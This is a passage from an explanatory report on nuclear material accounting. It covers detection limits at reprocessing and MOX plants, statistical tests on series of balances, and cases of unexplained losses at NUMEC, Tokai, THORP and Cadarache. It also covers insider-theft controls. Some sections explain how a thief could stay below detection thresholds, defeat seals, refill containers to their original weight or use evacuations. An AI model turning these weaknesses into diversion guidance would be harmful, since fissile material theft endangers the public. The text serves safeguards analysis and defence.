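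According to the chapter, the IAEA had accepted that large plants could not meet the 8 kg goal, and for a time it used a weaker "accountancy verification goal", based on what the instruments at a given plant could achieve. The formula was E = 3.29σA, where σ is the relative measurement uncertainty and A is the plutonium throughput between inventories. The factor 3.29 is the unrounded value behind the 3.3 sigma rule. The IAEA's 1991 criteria omitted the term. Some observers took the omission as a sign of stricter standards, while Lyman suspected that it hid embarrassing results.

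Miller had named three developments that could change his conclusion: smaller errors in the chemical process area, weekly balances, and better measurement of plutonium in waste. Lyman found little progress on any of them. The IAEA's expected uncertainty for a balance at a reprocessing plant was 1% in 1990 and still 1% in 2001. Weekly balances were hard to achieve because a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week. New neutron counters measured clean plutonium more precisely, but they improved measurements of dirty, uneven waste much less.

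The unchanged 1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is a reference value for plants in general and could stay the same while the best plants improved. But a plant would have to improve enormously to change the conclusion. Shirley Johnson, who had led the Rokkasho project in the IAEA's safeguards department, told Lyman in 2006 that the overall uncertainty there might turn out to be 0.7% or 0.8%, and that the plant would still miss the 8 kg goal. An uncertainty of 0.7% on 8,000 kg is 56 kg, which still makes the detectable loss about 185 kg. Johnson's statement, which appears in Sokolski's collection, strengthens the case considerably, because Lyman's 2005 draft had only unnamed private communications to support this point.

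Kuperman and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2014, but their paper is not independent confirmation, because Lyman was one of its three authors and much of the reasoning is his.

Lyman also thought that the IAEA was too reluctant to accept false alarms. He argued that people had put up with more false alarms at airports after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and would do the same for plutonium. Accepting more of them could help at a plant like the invented workshop, but not at one as large as Rokkasho. To detect a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability when sigma MUF is 80 kg, inspectors would have to raise the alarm unless the balance showed an apparent gain of more than 124 kg. If no plutonium were missing, they would still have a false alarm to investigate in 94 years out of 100.

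### Closing the balance more often

Near-real-time accountancy addresses the throughput problem most directly. Operators measure the material inside the running process and close the balance every few days or weeks, instead of waiting for the annual clean-out. Less plutonium passes through in each period, so each balance has a smaller error. In the Los Alamos paper *The Role of Near-Real-Time Accounting in International Safeguards for Reprocessing Plants*, Hakkila, Dietz and Shipley proposed combining near-real-time and conventional accounting, and judged that the combination "may meet" the IAEA's goals at the time.

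Closing the balance more often makes an abrupt loss much easier to detect. Suppose the 8,000 kg plant runs for 50 weeks and closes its balance weekly. It handles 160 kg a week. If the accountant could ignore inventory errors, sigma MUF for each weekly balance would be 1% of that, or 1.6 kg.

With fifty tests a year and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, at least one false alarm a year would be almost certain. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the year at 5%, the accountant has to raise the weekly threshold from 1.65 to about 3.1 sigma. The plant can then detect a loss of about 7.6 kg in a single week with 95% probability, which is just good enough.

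Inventory errors matter a great deal in practice, because the plant has to measure its stock at the start and end of every week. Suppose the tanks and pipes hold 200 kg and random errors in measuring it come to 1%, or 2 kg each time. Sigma MUF for the week doubles to about 3.2 kg, and the detectable loss rises to about 15 kg. One of the systems at Rokkasho for measuring plutonium inside the process had a total uncertainty of 6%, according to Lyman's chapter in Sokolski. Some of that will be systematic and will cancel between one week and the next if the stock stays about the same, but the rest will not. Lyman also had a practical reason for doubt, because a large leak at a British reprocessing plant had gone unnoticed for months even though its operator described near-real-time accountancy there as fully operational.

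Slow losses are harder to detect. Someone who takes 8 kg over the year in equal weekly amounts removes 160 g a week, which is a tenth of the weekly sigma MUF under even the most favourable assumption, so no single balance will reveal the loss. The accountant can add the weekly results together, but the errors then add up too. If the 1% error were entirely random and independent from week to week, it would come to about 11 kg over the year, and the detectable loss would be about 37 kg. If it were a calibration bias that lasted all year, it would come to 80 kg, and the detectable loss would again be 264 kg. Recalibrating more often helps only if each calibration has a new, independent error. It doesn't help when the bias comes from the reference standard, because every recalibration against that standard repeats the bias.

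More generally, drawing many small balances in place of one large one does not help an operator detect a loss spread over the whole period. In *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, Avenhaus and Jaech found that the best test for such a loss uses only the total balance. One week's closing inventory is the next week's opening inventory, so adding up the weekly MUFs cancels every intermediate inventory and leaves the annual balance. The same is true of splitting a plant into smaller areas. Avenhaus and Jaech considered only random errors, but Sandia National Laboratories reports that later work by Burr and Hamada found the same limit with systematic errors included.

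The result assumes a fixed false-alarm rate and a loss pattern that the accountant does not know in advance. It concerns only the probability of detection. More frequent balances still give earlier warning, narrow the search, and are far better at detecting an abrupt loss. They may be slightly worse at detecting a thief or a government that takes a little material at a time.

### Tests on a series of balances

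Statisticians have tried to get both advantages by testing the monthly or weekly results as a series. The simplest such test uses the cumulative MUF (CUMUF), the running total of all the balances so far.

Successive balances aren't independent, which complicates the choice of threshold. If staff overstate the stock at the end of March, the March MUF comes out too low and the April MUF too high by the same amount. A long-lasting calibration bias in the receipts pushes every month's MUF in the same direction. The SITMUF transformation (standardised independently transformed MUF) removes these correlations. Each month, the accountant predicts the MUF from the earlier balances, subtracts the prediction from the actual MUF, and divides the remainder by its standard deviation. The resulting numbers are independent, and each has a standard deviation of one when nothing is missing.

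Page's test, a method from industrial quality control, then looks for a run of slightly high values:

Pⱼ = max(0, Pⱼ₋₁ + yⱼ − k)

P starts at zero, yⱼ is the standardised result for month j, and k is a small allowance that the accountant subtracts each month. The alarm goes off when P passes a threshold. Suppose k is 0.5 and the first five results are 0.8, 1.1, −0.2, 1.4 and 0.9. None of them exceeds 1.65 on its own, but the successive values of P are 0.3, 0.9, 0.2, 1.1 and 1.5. In an ordinary month the allowance brings P back towards zero. P can't go below zero, so a long run of ordinary months can't build up a negative score that would offset a later theft.

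The test works best when k is half the size of the loss per period. The accountant doesn't know that size, so analysts at some plants could run two Page's tests together. One would use a large k and a low threshold to detect abrupt losses, and the other would use a small k and a high threshold to detect slow ones.

Bonner and colleagues, most of whom worked at the IAEA, compared 13 such tests by simulation. Their model is a small electrochemical plant with one input, one output and one stock of material. It takes in 4 kg a month and closes 12 monthly balances. They set each test to give a false alarm in 5% of years, ran 100,000 simulated years, and counted how often each test caught several patterns of loss. They did this for three cases:

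- **Case 1:** a stock of 40 kg, with random and systematic errors of 1% each.
- **Case 2:** the same errors with a stock of 4 kg.
- **Case 3:** a systematic error of 2%. The paper gives the stock as 40 kg, but the correlations it prints fit its own formula only if the stock is 4 kg, as in case 2.

The slow loss in the table is 0.3 times the sigma MUF of one monthly balance, repeated each month for a year. The abrupt loss is three times that sigma, all in month six. The last row shows the best result any test could achieve if the accountant knew the loss pattern beforehand.

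| Test | Slow loss, case 1 | Slow loss, case 2 | Slow loss, case 3 | Abrupt loss, case 1 | Abrupt loss, case 2 | Abrupt loss, case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each monthly MUF alone | 7% | 7% | 7% | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| CUMUF | 26% | 7% | 6% | 64% | 5% | 5% |
| Page's test on SITMUF | 71% | 9% | 7% | 99% | 63% | 93% |
| Two Page's tests on SITMUF | 74% | 10% | 7% | 98% | 76% | 98% |
| Best possible | 82% | 15% | 11% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

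In case 1, testing each month separately would almost never detect the slow loss, while Page's test detects it seven times in ten. Page's test does better because most of the error in that plant is random error in measuring the large stock, which averages out over a series of months.

In cases 2 and 3, systematic error in the flows dominates. Even the best possible test detects the slow loss only 15% of the time in case 2 and 11% in case 3, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, because a steady loss looks the same in the accounts as a steady bias. A loss that varies within the year is easier to detect, since a constant bias affects every month equally and cancels out when months are compared. In case 3, Page's test detected a loss confined to four consecutive months 83% of the time.

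The percentages are hard to compare between cases because each loss is a multiple of that plant's own sigma MUF. By the paper's formula, the slow loss adds up to about 2.1 kg over the year in case 1, 0.35 kg in case 2 and 0.5 kg in case 3. The plant in case 2 is better than the plant in case 1 at detecting a loss of a given number of kilograms. A single test on its annual total would catch a slow loss of 2.1 kg about nine times in ten. Comparing cases 2 and 3 is more informative, because doubling the systematic error made the loss harder to find even though the loss was larger.

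CUMUF's poor score in case 1 is also consistent with Avenhaus and Jaech. The simulation tested the running total every month, so it needed a high threshold to avoid false alarms. A single test at the end of the year would have detected the same slow loss about 73% of the time, roughly as often as Page's test, but could not have given an earlier warning.

Bonner and colleagues then assumed that the plant had misjudged its errors, by 30% for the random part and 50% for the systematic part. For the four-month loss in case 1, the detection probability of Page's test on SITMUF stayed between 96% and 100%, while that of CUMUF ranged from 11% to 92%. This is a strong practical argument for Page's test, because real plants never know their errors exactly. But the model plant handles only 48 kg a year, and the study does not show that the same tests would detect a loss of 8 kg from 8,000 kg.

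### Monitoring the process, and using seals and cameras

The remaining replies to Miller do not depend on the material balance. In process monitoring, instruments track levels, flows and other signs of how the plant is running, and inspectors compare the readings with the operator's declarations. Piping solution to an undeclared tank may show up in those readings even when the amount is far too small to affect the annual MUF.

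The IAEA relied heavily on this at Rokkasho. Johnson explained that "we had to compensate for lack of detection capabilities", and that the IAEA did so by continuously monitoring all the major flows of nuclear material. The approach took 15 years to develop. Lyman (in Sokolski) raises two objections to it. First, the IAEA's team had called open cooperation between the inspectors, the government and the operator the most important factor in its success, and inspectors could not expect such cooperation from a State that intended to cheat. Second, the IAEA shared an on-site laboratory with the operator to save money, which created opportunities for tampering.

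Seals and cameras are cheaper and simpler. Reprocessing plants have put seals on tanks of plutonium solution to show whether anyone has removed material, and cameras over the pools where spent fuel waits to be reprocessed. Kuperman and colleagues support both but argue that they cannot replace better accounting, because much of a reprocessing plant consists of pipes, valves, pumps and tanks that no set of cameras or seals can cover.

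They also can't be combined with the balance in one calculation. An accountant can calculate that an annual balance has a 6% chance of revealing the loss of 8 kg. Bonner and colleagues consider the equivalent probability for smart cameras or remote radiation detectors difficult to quantify and leave it out of their study. The extra equipment at a plant like Rokkasho surely makes diversion harder, but nobody has a figure for the smallest loss that the whole system would reliably detect.

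## What happens when material cannot be accounted for?

Many things besides a failed balance test can start an investigation. In NSS 25-G, the IAEA asks each plant to define in advance what counts as an "irregularity", a possible sign that someone has removed material. Its examples include a statistically significant MUF, a missing can, a broken seal, a can on the wrong shelf, an unrecorded can, a failed camera and an allegation of theft.

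### The steps of an investigation

Suppose the workshop in the invented MOX plant closes its next balance with a MUF of 5.0 kg of plutonium, above the alarm threshold of 3.1 kg.

Staff check the records first, because this is quick and disturbs nothing in the plant. They redo the arithmetic, look for transposed digits and compare the ledger with the delivery papers. They find that someone entered a receipt of 2.0 kg twice. Correcting the entry lowers both the book inventory and the MUF by 2.0 kg, leaving a MUF of 3.0 kg.

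Although that is just below the threshold, investigators still need to look as hard for errors that would increase the MUF as for errors that shrink it. If they look only for errors that shrink it, and stop once it falls below the threshold, they will explain away real losses along with false ones.

Staff next measure the material again, starting with the items whose values were least certain, such as dirty scrap. The IAEA recommends doing this promptly, while people still remember what happened and the material has been processed as little further as possible. They analyze the scrap again and find an extra 0.3 kg, which brings the MUF down to 2.7 kg. They then hold radiation detectors against the ducts and filters to look for hold-up, and measure the waste drums again. They estimate that the deposit in the ducts has grown by 1.2 kg since the last inventory. That leaves 1.5 kg, which measurement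 error could easily explain, although the 1.2 kg estimate is uncertain.

Throughout the search, staff store the doubtful items separately. In a serious case, they also restrict the movement of people and material in the affected area. If the discrepancy persists, managers can stop work and order an emergency inventory, in which staff recount everything and take measurements to confirm the count.

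The order changes when theft looks possible from the start. If a sealed can of plutonium is missing, the IAEA recommends immediately notifying the plant's management, its security and accounting managers, and the national authority, and then searching for the can.

Investigators finish by writing a report on what happened, what they did about it and how the plant will prevent it from happening again. The IAEA also recommends reviewing past reports together, since several small irregularities may have a common cause. It wants every irregularity resolved, but some plants have been unable to resolve one for years.

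The IAEA also warns that someone may have created an irregularity on purpose to disguise a theft. A worker who has taken powder from one can might break the seals on several others to make it look like carelessness. A clerk could enter the same receipt twice so that, after plutonium is stolen, a colleague will find the mistake and think it explains the loss. Investigators who find an error therefore also need evidence from someone else, such as the shipper's own papers, that the error accounts for the missing amount.

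### NUMEC: an unexplained loss of enriched uranium

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) made uranium fuel at Apollo, Pennsylvania, much of it from uranium owned by the US Atomic Energy Commission. In early 1965 the Commission's Oak Ridge office took a routine inventory and found too little high-enriched uranium. A second team supervised another inventory that November. By early 1966 the Commission had concluded that 178 kg of uranium-235 was missing from about eight years of operations. It could attribute 84 kg to known kinds of processing loss. Mattson writes in *The NUMEC Affair*, a collection of declassified documents, that the remaining 93.8 kg, nearly four significant quantities, had no explanation.

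Congress asked its auditors to find out why. The General Accounting Office's *Review of Accountability Controls Over Special Nuclear Materials* (1967) traced the problem to a 1955 decision. The Commission had set few accounting rules because it assumed that companies would look after such expensive material as "prudent businessmen", since they had to pay for whatever they lost and the law set severe penalties for misusing it. The Commission's surveys repeatedly found weaknesses at NUMEC, but it mostly responded with suggestions.

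By the end of 1966 NUMEC had received about 21,750 kg of uranium-235 and shipped 19,865 kg. It reported an inventory of 1,625 kg and losses of 260 kg, which equals the amount received minus the amounts shipped and in inventory. The auditors could not tie the losses to particular jobs, parts of the plant or periods, so they could not tell whether the uranium had gone in one night or over several years.

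The innocent explanation is that the uranium was lost in processing. Reported losses were 1.2% of receipts overall, but on one contract for Westinghouse 61 kg, or 6% of the uranium, was missing. NUMEC called that operation "extremely dirty and dusty", and a Westinghouse official confirmed that the job was difficult and that nobody had comparable experience. In spring 1967 about half of NUMEC's uranium inventory was in scrap residues, which are hard to measure. NUMEC paid for the missing uranium and maintained that other processing losses could account for the part the Commission had not explained.

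Later figures give this explanation less support. The total rose to 269 kg within three years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, near the end of its oversight of the plant, told the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) that 337 kg would remain unaccounted for after dismantling. If most of the uranium had been sitting in ducts and filters, dismantling should have recovered it, though it would not have recovered uranium that left in badly measured waste or through the drains and chimneys.

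The other explanation is that someone sent the uranium to Israel for its nuclear weapons programme. Mattson, who has written a book in support of this view, sets out several kinds of evidence:

- **Contacts.** NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, had set up a joint company with the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission. FBI reports describe his dealings with Israeli officials whom investigators believed to work in scientific intelligence. Four Israelis with links to intelligence visited Apollo in September 1968.
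- **A witness.** In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that one night in early 1965 he had seen armed strangers loading what looked like canisters of high-enriched uranium onto a truck. He said that the shipping papers gave Israel as the destination, and that a manager later threatened him to keep quiet.
- **Samples.** In a diary entry of June 1978, Glenn Seaborg, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had found American enriched uranium near Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex. Other accounts trace it to the enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. Portsmouth was the only source of uranium enriched to 97.7%, which was fuel for US naval reactors, and NUMEC processed naval fuel.

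The visit of 1968 came three years after the shortage appeared, so it can't explain the original loss. The witness spoke 15 years after the event, and the plant's later owner had dismissed him. The samples would be the best evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory or motives, but the CIA has not released the measurements. Even if it did, they would show where the uranium was enriched without proving that it passed through Apollo. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that government investigators had acknowledged no meaningful correlation between the samples and the uranium processed at NUMEC. Mattson disputes this.

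The Commission said at the time that it had no evidence of diversion, but Mattson finds no sign that it or the FBI looked for any when the shortage was discovered. FBI agents who interviewed Shapiro in June 1966 did not ask him about the missing uranium. The Commission's staff had warned in February 1966 that its accounting system relied on honesty and might not reveal a deliberate, systematic diversion.

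The General Accounting Office returned to the case in 1978 and could not say whether a diversion had occurred. FBI agents told its auditors that there was circumstantial information but "no substantive proof", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010). The Justice Department never prosecuted Shapiro, who died in 2016. In *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?*, Gilinsky and Mattson (2014) say they are persuaded that it did. Mattson calls the evidence strong but not incontrovertible. That seems a fair description of the overall case for theft, but no published evidence shows how much of the 93.8 kg, if any, was taken away in a truck.

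### Tokai fuel plant: plutonium in the glove boxes

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai in Japan began making MOX fuel in 1988. Operators soon noticed that unusually large amounts of powder were sticking inside the glove boxes. PNC, which ran the plant, designed a system with help from Los Alamos to measure the deposits from outside the boxes.

By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium, or more than eight significant quantities. The measuring system suggested that the plutonium was in the boxes, but its overall uncertainty was about 15%, or more than 10 kg. Even if all 69 kg was hold-up, the IAEA could not rule out with 95% confidence that someone had diverted 8 kg.

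The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the boxes, take out the powder and analyse it in a laboratory, but PNC refused. According to Kuperman and colleagues, the dispute continued until the Nuclear Control Institute, the campaigning group that had published Miller's paper, made the shortage public in 1994. PNC then closed the plant, recovered the powder and replaced the old glove boxes, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

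Hold-up therefore explained most of the shortage. But PNC took more than two years after the disclosure to confirm this, whereas the IAEA aimed to detect a diversion within a month. Kuperman and colleagues add that the final figure was still at least one significant quantity.

The Tokai site had a similar problem with scrap. Press reports in the mid-1990s said the scrap contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium, and measurements of the dirtiest scrap had errors of 10 to 50%. An error of 10% on 150 kg is 15 kg, so by the 3.3 sigma rule inspectors could count on detecting only a diversion of about 50 kg or more. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme in which PNC would gradually make the scrap more uniform, so that laboratory samples would represent it better.

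### Tokai reprocessing plant: plutonium that existed on paper

Tokai's reprocessing plant had been running since 1977. Nobody can weigh the plutonium in a spent fuel assembly before dissolving the fuel, so the shipper's figure is a calculation of how much the reactor should have made. The plant then dissolves the fuel and measures the plutonium.

In January 2003 Japan disclosed that the plutonium measured over the plant's lifetime was 206 kg less than estimated, nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant was thought to have processed. The government revised this account a few months later.

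| Explanation | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Discarded with high-level liquid waste | 106 |
| Decayed into americium-241 | 29 |
| Left in the metal tubes that had held the fuel | 12 |
| Still unexplained | 59 |
| **Total** | **206** |

Kuperman and colleagues question how Japan could know these amounts so precisely. Their doubt applies most to the waste, which includes the largest entry and is poorly measured. Decay is easier to calculate. Half of any plutonium-241 turns into americium in about 14 years, so a shipper's figure becomes too high if the fuel waits a long time for reprocessing. Correcting the figure requires a good estimate of how much plutonium-241 the fuel contained at the start.

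The remaining 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities. But it is less than 1% of what went through the plant, and so no larger than the uncertainty the IAEA expected in a balance at a reprocessing plant. A small, persistent overestimate in the reactor calculations could have produced the difference without any plutonium going missing. Japan's published figures don't show whether that happened.

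### THORP: a leak that staff took for a paperwork error

THORP, the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield in England, measured dissolved spent fuel in two "accountancy tanks". The tanks hung from the roof of a sealed, heavily shielded room so that staff could weigh them. Investigators believe a pipe feeding one tank began to crack around July 2004 and the break became much worse on 15 January 2005. By April, about 83,000 litres of highly radioactive solution had collected on the room's floor.

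Accounting had contributed to the failure. From 1996 operators stirred the tanks longer and more vigorously, often when they were only partly full, to see if this would improve the plutonium and uranium measurements. According to *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006), written by staff of the operator's group, the tanks' movement eventually fatigued the pipe. Engineers had earlier removed the blocks that limited this movement, and the operating instructions did not stress how much the stirring had to be restricted as a result.

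The accountants found the problem by comparing the contents of the fuel, as calculated from reactor records, with the measurements in the tanks. They did this for each campaign, a run of one customer's fuel. The difference normally stayed within 0.45%. Nuclear Engineering International gives the sequence from the operator's inquiry:

- **August 2004:** The difference for one campaign was 0.59%, slightly outside the normal range. It caused no concern.
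- **17 March 2005:** The next campaign showed a difference of 3%. A second check confirmed it, but staff blamed the complicated calculation.
- **22 March:** The safeguards department met to review the results. Early figures for a third campaign looked normal, so work continued.
- **13–14 April:** Final results for the first and third campaigns showed differences of 3.9% and 9%.
- **15 April:** Staff requested a camera inspection for that weekend. Operations managers did not know the reason for it and put it off.
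- **19–20 April:** The plant shut down, and the camera showed the solution on the floor.

Operators had several chances to find the leak sooner. In August 2004 a sample from a drainage pit in the room contained 50 g of uranium per litre, but the computer link to the laboratory was down, and nobody entered the faxed result until the leak came to light. Two later samples from another pit also contained uranium, but staff did not act on them. The level gauge had produced more than 100 false alarms and was stuck at a normal reading during the inspection. Burrows and colleagues add that the plant's computers had recorded a growing gap between the volume sent to the accountancy tank and the volume received, but operators did not routinely check these records.

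The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) explains that staff at every level thought a loss of this size had to be a paperwork mistake. They trusted the plant's welded pipes and assumed that any leak would set off an alarm. Euratom's inspectors also had access to the accounts and gave no warning either.

Estimates of the loss still differ. Kuperman and colleagues give 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium, while Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* gives 22 tonnes and 160 kg. At the typical concentration of 250 g of uranium per litre, 83,000 litres of solution would contain about 21 tonnes. By either estimate, at least 20 significant quantities of plutonium lay on the floor. The solution never left the building, and the operator had recovered it by June 2005.

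### Cadarache: more plutonium than the operator expected

The MOX fuel plant at Cadarache in France ran from 1961 to 2004. When it closed, its former operator, Areva, estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the glove boxes. During dismantling in 2009, the French Atomic Energy Commission announced that workers had already collected 22 kg and that the total might reach 39 kg. In October of that year, France's nuclear safety authority ordered the work to stop.

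If the projection was right, the hold-up was 39 kg, and Areva, which expected 8 kg, had underestimated it by 31 kg, or almost four significant quantities. Kuperman and colleagues put the underestimate at almost five, but that matches the whole 39 kg, without subtracting the 8 kg.

Finding extra plutonium is partly reassuring because it shows that this material had not left the plant. But nobody had known for certain that it was there. If a worker had scraped 10 kg from the boxes before dismantling began, the demolition crew would have collected 12 kg instead of 22 kg, still more than Areva expected. The discovery also doesn't show when the plutonium settled in the boxes, and it may have built up over the plant's four decades of operation.

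Euratom had already reported an "unacceptable amount" of unaccounted-for plutonium at the plant in 2002. The operator attributed it to differences between its own measurements and the inspectors', and to poorly defined material in old records. Euratom's acceptance of this explanation became public only in September 2004. Lyman asks why problems in old records would have first appeared in 2002.

### What the accounts could establish

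| Case | What the accounts established | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| NUMEC | A shortage of 178 kg of uranium-235 by 1966 | When or where it arose, and whether anyone took it |
| Tokai fuel plant | A shortage of 69 kg of plutonium | That all of it was in the glove boxes |
| Tokai reprocessing plant | Measurements 206 kg below the estimates | Whether all of that plutonium had existed |
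| THORP | A growing loss between the fuel store and the accountancy tanks | Whether the cause was a leak, a diversion or an error |
| Cadarache | An estimate of 8 kg of hold-up | How much was really there |

The accounts were most useful at THORP. Staff there drew up a comparison for each campaign and for one section of the plant, so when they finally believed the result, they knew roughly where to inspect with a camera. At Apollo the auditors had one total covering many jobs over several years, so they had no particular place to look and little chance of finding fresh evidence.

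Investigators needed a camera to find the cause at THORP, and workers had to open the equipment at the Tokai fuel plant and Cadarache. The accounts alone did not establish the cause at any of these three plants. The searches succeeded because the material was still inside the building. If someone had removed it, the searches would have found nothing and the discrepancy would have remained unexplained, as it did at Apollo.

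The delays also had different causes. THORP's staff had a clear warning for a month and did not believe it. At the Tokai fuel plant, everyone agreed there was a shortage, but the IAEA had to persuade the operator to stop production and pay for an expensive clean-out. Better instruments could have shortened the dispute at Tokai, but would have done little at THORP, where managers already had a difference several times the normal limit.

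### Why a large national total is not evidence of theft

The largest published inventory differences come from the United States. The Department of Energy reported a cumulative difference of about 2.8 tonnes of plutonium for 1944 to 1994, and about 2.4 tonnes in an update that ran to 2009. For high-enriched uranium, it reported about 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235 up to September 1996. Based on the IAEA's significant quantities, the first plutonium figure would be enough for 350 weapons and the uranium figure for 128.

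That division is misleading because it counts the whole difference as material that left a plant. Much of the difference can come from errors in the estimates used to start the accounts. As at Tokai, the recorded amount of plutonium entering a reprocessing plant was partly an estimate. *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing and the Problems of Safeguarding* reports that federal reprocessing plants had no instruments that could precisely measure the weapons-usable material in spent fuel, and that measurements of the plants' radioactive waste were also inaccurate. The United States produced or acquired roughly 110 tonnes of plutonium. If the estimates were 1% too high on average, that error alone would create an apparent loss of more than a tonne.

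Small systematic errors also accumulate. If one faulty standard makes a plant's balance 4 kg too high every year, the total error reaches 200 kg after 50 years. Unrecovered hold-up and badly measured waste add to the difference.

The total also cannot rule out theft. Someone who stole 8 kg of plutonium would have added only 0.3% to a difference of 2.8 tonnes, and an unrelated apparent gain at another plant could have cancelled it out. To look for a theft, investigators have to compare each balance at each plant with the measurement error expected for that period, and check whether unexplained losses cluster in one place or recur year after year.

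## How does accounting help to catch a thief inside the plant?

Fences and armed guards protect a plant against intruders, but they offer much less protection against an employee whose job is to handle plutonium. *Nuclear Security Objectives of an NMAC System* (West, 2018), a training course from Los Alamos, describes a plant with the best guards, fences and weapons in the world. When the workers go through the checkpoint and drive off at the end of a shift, the guards may be unable to tell whether any of them has stolen nuclear material. To find out, someone has to compare what is still in the plant with what ought to be there.

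An insider already has access to the material, knows how the plant works and has time to plan. The IAEA warns in NSS 25-G that an insider could be a manager, an accountant, a guard, a maintenance worker or a contractor. *Using an NMAC System Enhanced for Nuclear Security*, by Williams, Pope and Brodnax, adds escorted visitors and people with remote access to the plant's computers. According to the same paper, reports from the IAEA's incident database suggest that most known thefts of nuclear material involved an insider. Insiders can hide a theft more easily than outsiders can, so their share of all thefts may be even higher.

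### Abrupt and protracted theft

The IAEA distinguishes abrupt theft, in which someone takes the material in a single event, from protracted theft, in which someone takes small amounts on several occasions. An annual material balance is poorly suited to detecting either.

Accounting detects an abrupt theft too late to stop it. Someone who takes a can of plutonium the day after an inventory has almost a year before the next one. Williams and colleagues consider detection timely only if it prevents the thief from completing the theft, so the plant may have only a few hours to detect it.

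The material balance is often too coarse to detect protracted theft. The smallest loss that the workshop in the invented MOX plant can reliably detect over a year is 6.2 kg of plutonium. Williams (2014), in *On the Importance of MC&A to Nuclear Security*, argues that losing control of 500 g of plutonium, about a twelfth of that amount, would be cause for alarm, and that the theft of a single gram would be cause for concern. ("MC&A", material control and accounting, is the American term for NMAC.)

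West nevertheless calls NMAC the primary way to detect protracted theft. That is plausible only if the plant does much more than draw up an annual balance. A thief who must return many times gives the plant many chances to notice. If each theft had an independent 2% chance of discovery, someone who stole on 200 days would have a 98% chance of being caught at least once. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a method that worked once will probably work again. This supports the IAEA's advice to use several different kinds of control, so that one failure does not leave the material exposed.

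### Controls on people

Under the two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present during an activity. Both need to know the correct procedure and have a clear view of each other and the material. The IAEA's *Establishing a System for Control of Nuclear Material for Nuclear Security Purposes* (2019), a technical manual, recommends backing up the rule with doors that need two people to open them. The rule stops a worker from opening a can alone, but it fails if the second person isn't paying attention or is part of the theft.

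Separation of duties makes it harder for a worker who takes powder to change the accounts to hide the theft. One worker weighs a container and another enters the weight in the records. Workers who pack a shipment can't record it in the accounts without approval from someone in another department.

Managers also limit who can get near the material. They approve each person for particular areas and tasks, and withdraw that approval promptly when someone changes jobs. Repair workers without clearance need an escort. Staff keep unused material in a locked vault and take out only as much as they need, which limits what anyone could steal at one time. The IAEA also recommends controlling equipment such as cranes, empty sample vials and tools for removing seals.

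An emergency can let a thief get around many of these limits. Workers who leave during an unplanned evacuation may skip the usual exit checks, so a thief could set off an alarm to avoid them. The IAEA recommends preparing a procedure to check evacuated workers with radiation monitors.

### Seals and random checks

A tamper-indicating seal should show whether someone has opened a container, though it does not prevent them from opening it. Each seal has its own number, which staff compare with the records. Two people apply or remove it together, and staff destroy used seals so that nobody can reuse them. The IAEA advises against lead and wax seals because they are easy to copy. Staff also have to watch the container from when they measure its contents until they seal it, since a thief could otherwise remove some material before a colleague applies the seal.

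Suppose a thief defeats the seal on a can without leaving a trace, takes some powder and changes the records to show the amount that remains. According to the IAEA, the plant would discover the theft only through a verification measurement or as material unaccounted for at the next inventory. Even the measurement might not help, because the can would now match its falsified record. Investigators would need the original figure, so computers should keep a tamper-proof log of every change to the data, as the IAEA recommends.

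Between inventories, staff can check a random sample of containers to see whether each is in the right place with its seal intact. The IAEA gives a formula for the size of the sample:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

- n is the number of containers to check.
- N is the total number of containers.
- β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft.
- d is the smallest number of containers that a thief would have to empty to obtain the amount in question.

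In the IAEA's example, a store holds 1,000 containers with 100 g of uranium-235 in each. To steal 5 kg, a thief would have to empty at least 50. If the plant accepts a 1% chance of missing the theft, staff need to check 88 containers.

The same 88 checks would have only about a 9% chance of finding one stolen container. They also work only if the checkers can recognise a problem. If a thief has taken a few grams from a can and resealed it convincingly, reading the number and looking at the seal will not reveal the theft. Weighing the can may not help, because the thief could have added another powder to restore the weight. The theft is harder to hide from a radiation measurement, provided the measurement is precise enough to detect the missing amount.

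### Monitoring the process

Powder moving through a process has no seal or item number to check, but staff can compare the amount that goes into each part of the process with the amount that comes out. Hold-up (material left in the equipment), scrap and waste always cause some difference, so staff compare that difference with its usual value.

The IAEA gives the example of equipment that mills, sieves and blends plutonium and uranium oxides. On average, the output of a batch is 1,539 g less than the input, with a standard deviation of 483 g. Staff investigate any difference more than 1.65 standard deviations from the average, that is, below 742 g or above 2,336 g. (The IAEA prints the lower limit as 772 g, which doesn't match its own figures.) The IAEA also says that 95% of normal results would fall between these limits, but the correct figure is about 90%, so staff would have to investigate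 about one normal batch in ten.

A thief would have to take about 1.6 kg from one batch for the difference to have a 95% chance of exceeding the upper limit. Taking 50 g would raise that chance only from 5% to about 6%. Staff can detect smaller thefts by dividing the process into smaller parts, measuring more accurately and looking for trends over many batches. But they calculate the usual difference from past batches, so if someone was already stealing from those batches, the usual difference includes the theft.

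### Controls at the exits

Thieves also have to get the material out. The IAEA warns that they could use windows, drains, ventilation ducts and emergency exits as well as doors. It recommends covering windows and ducts with fine metal mesh, and monitoring drains.

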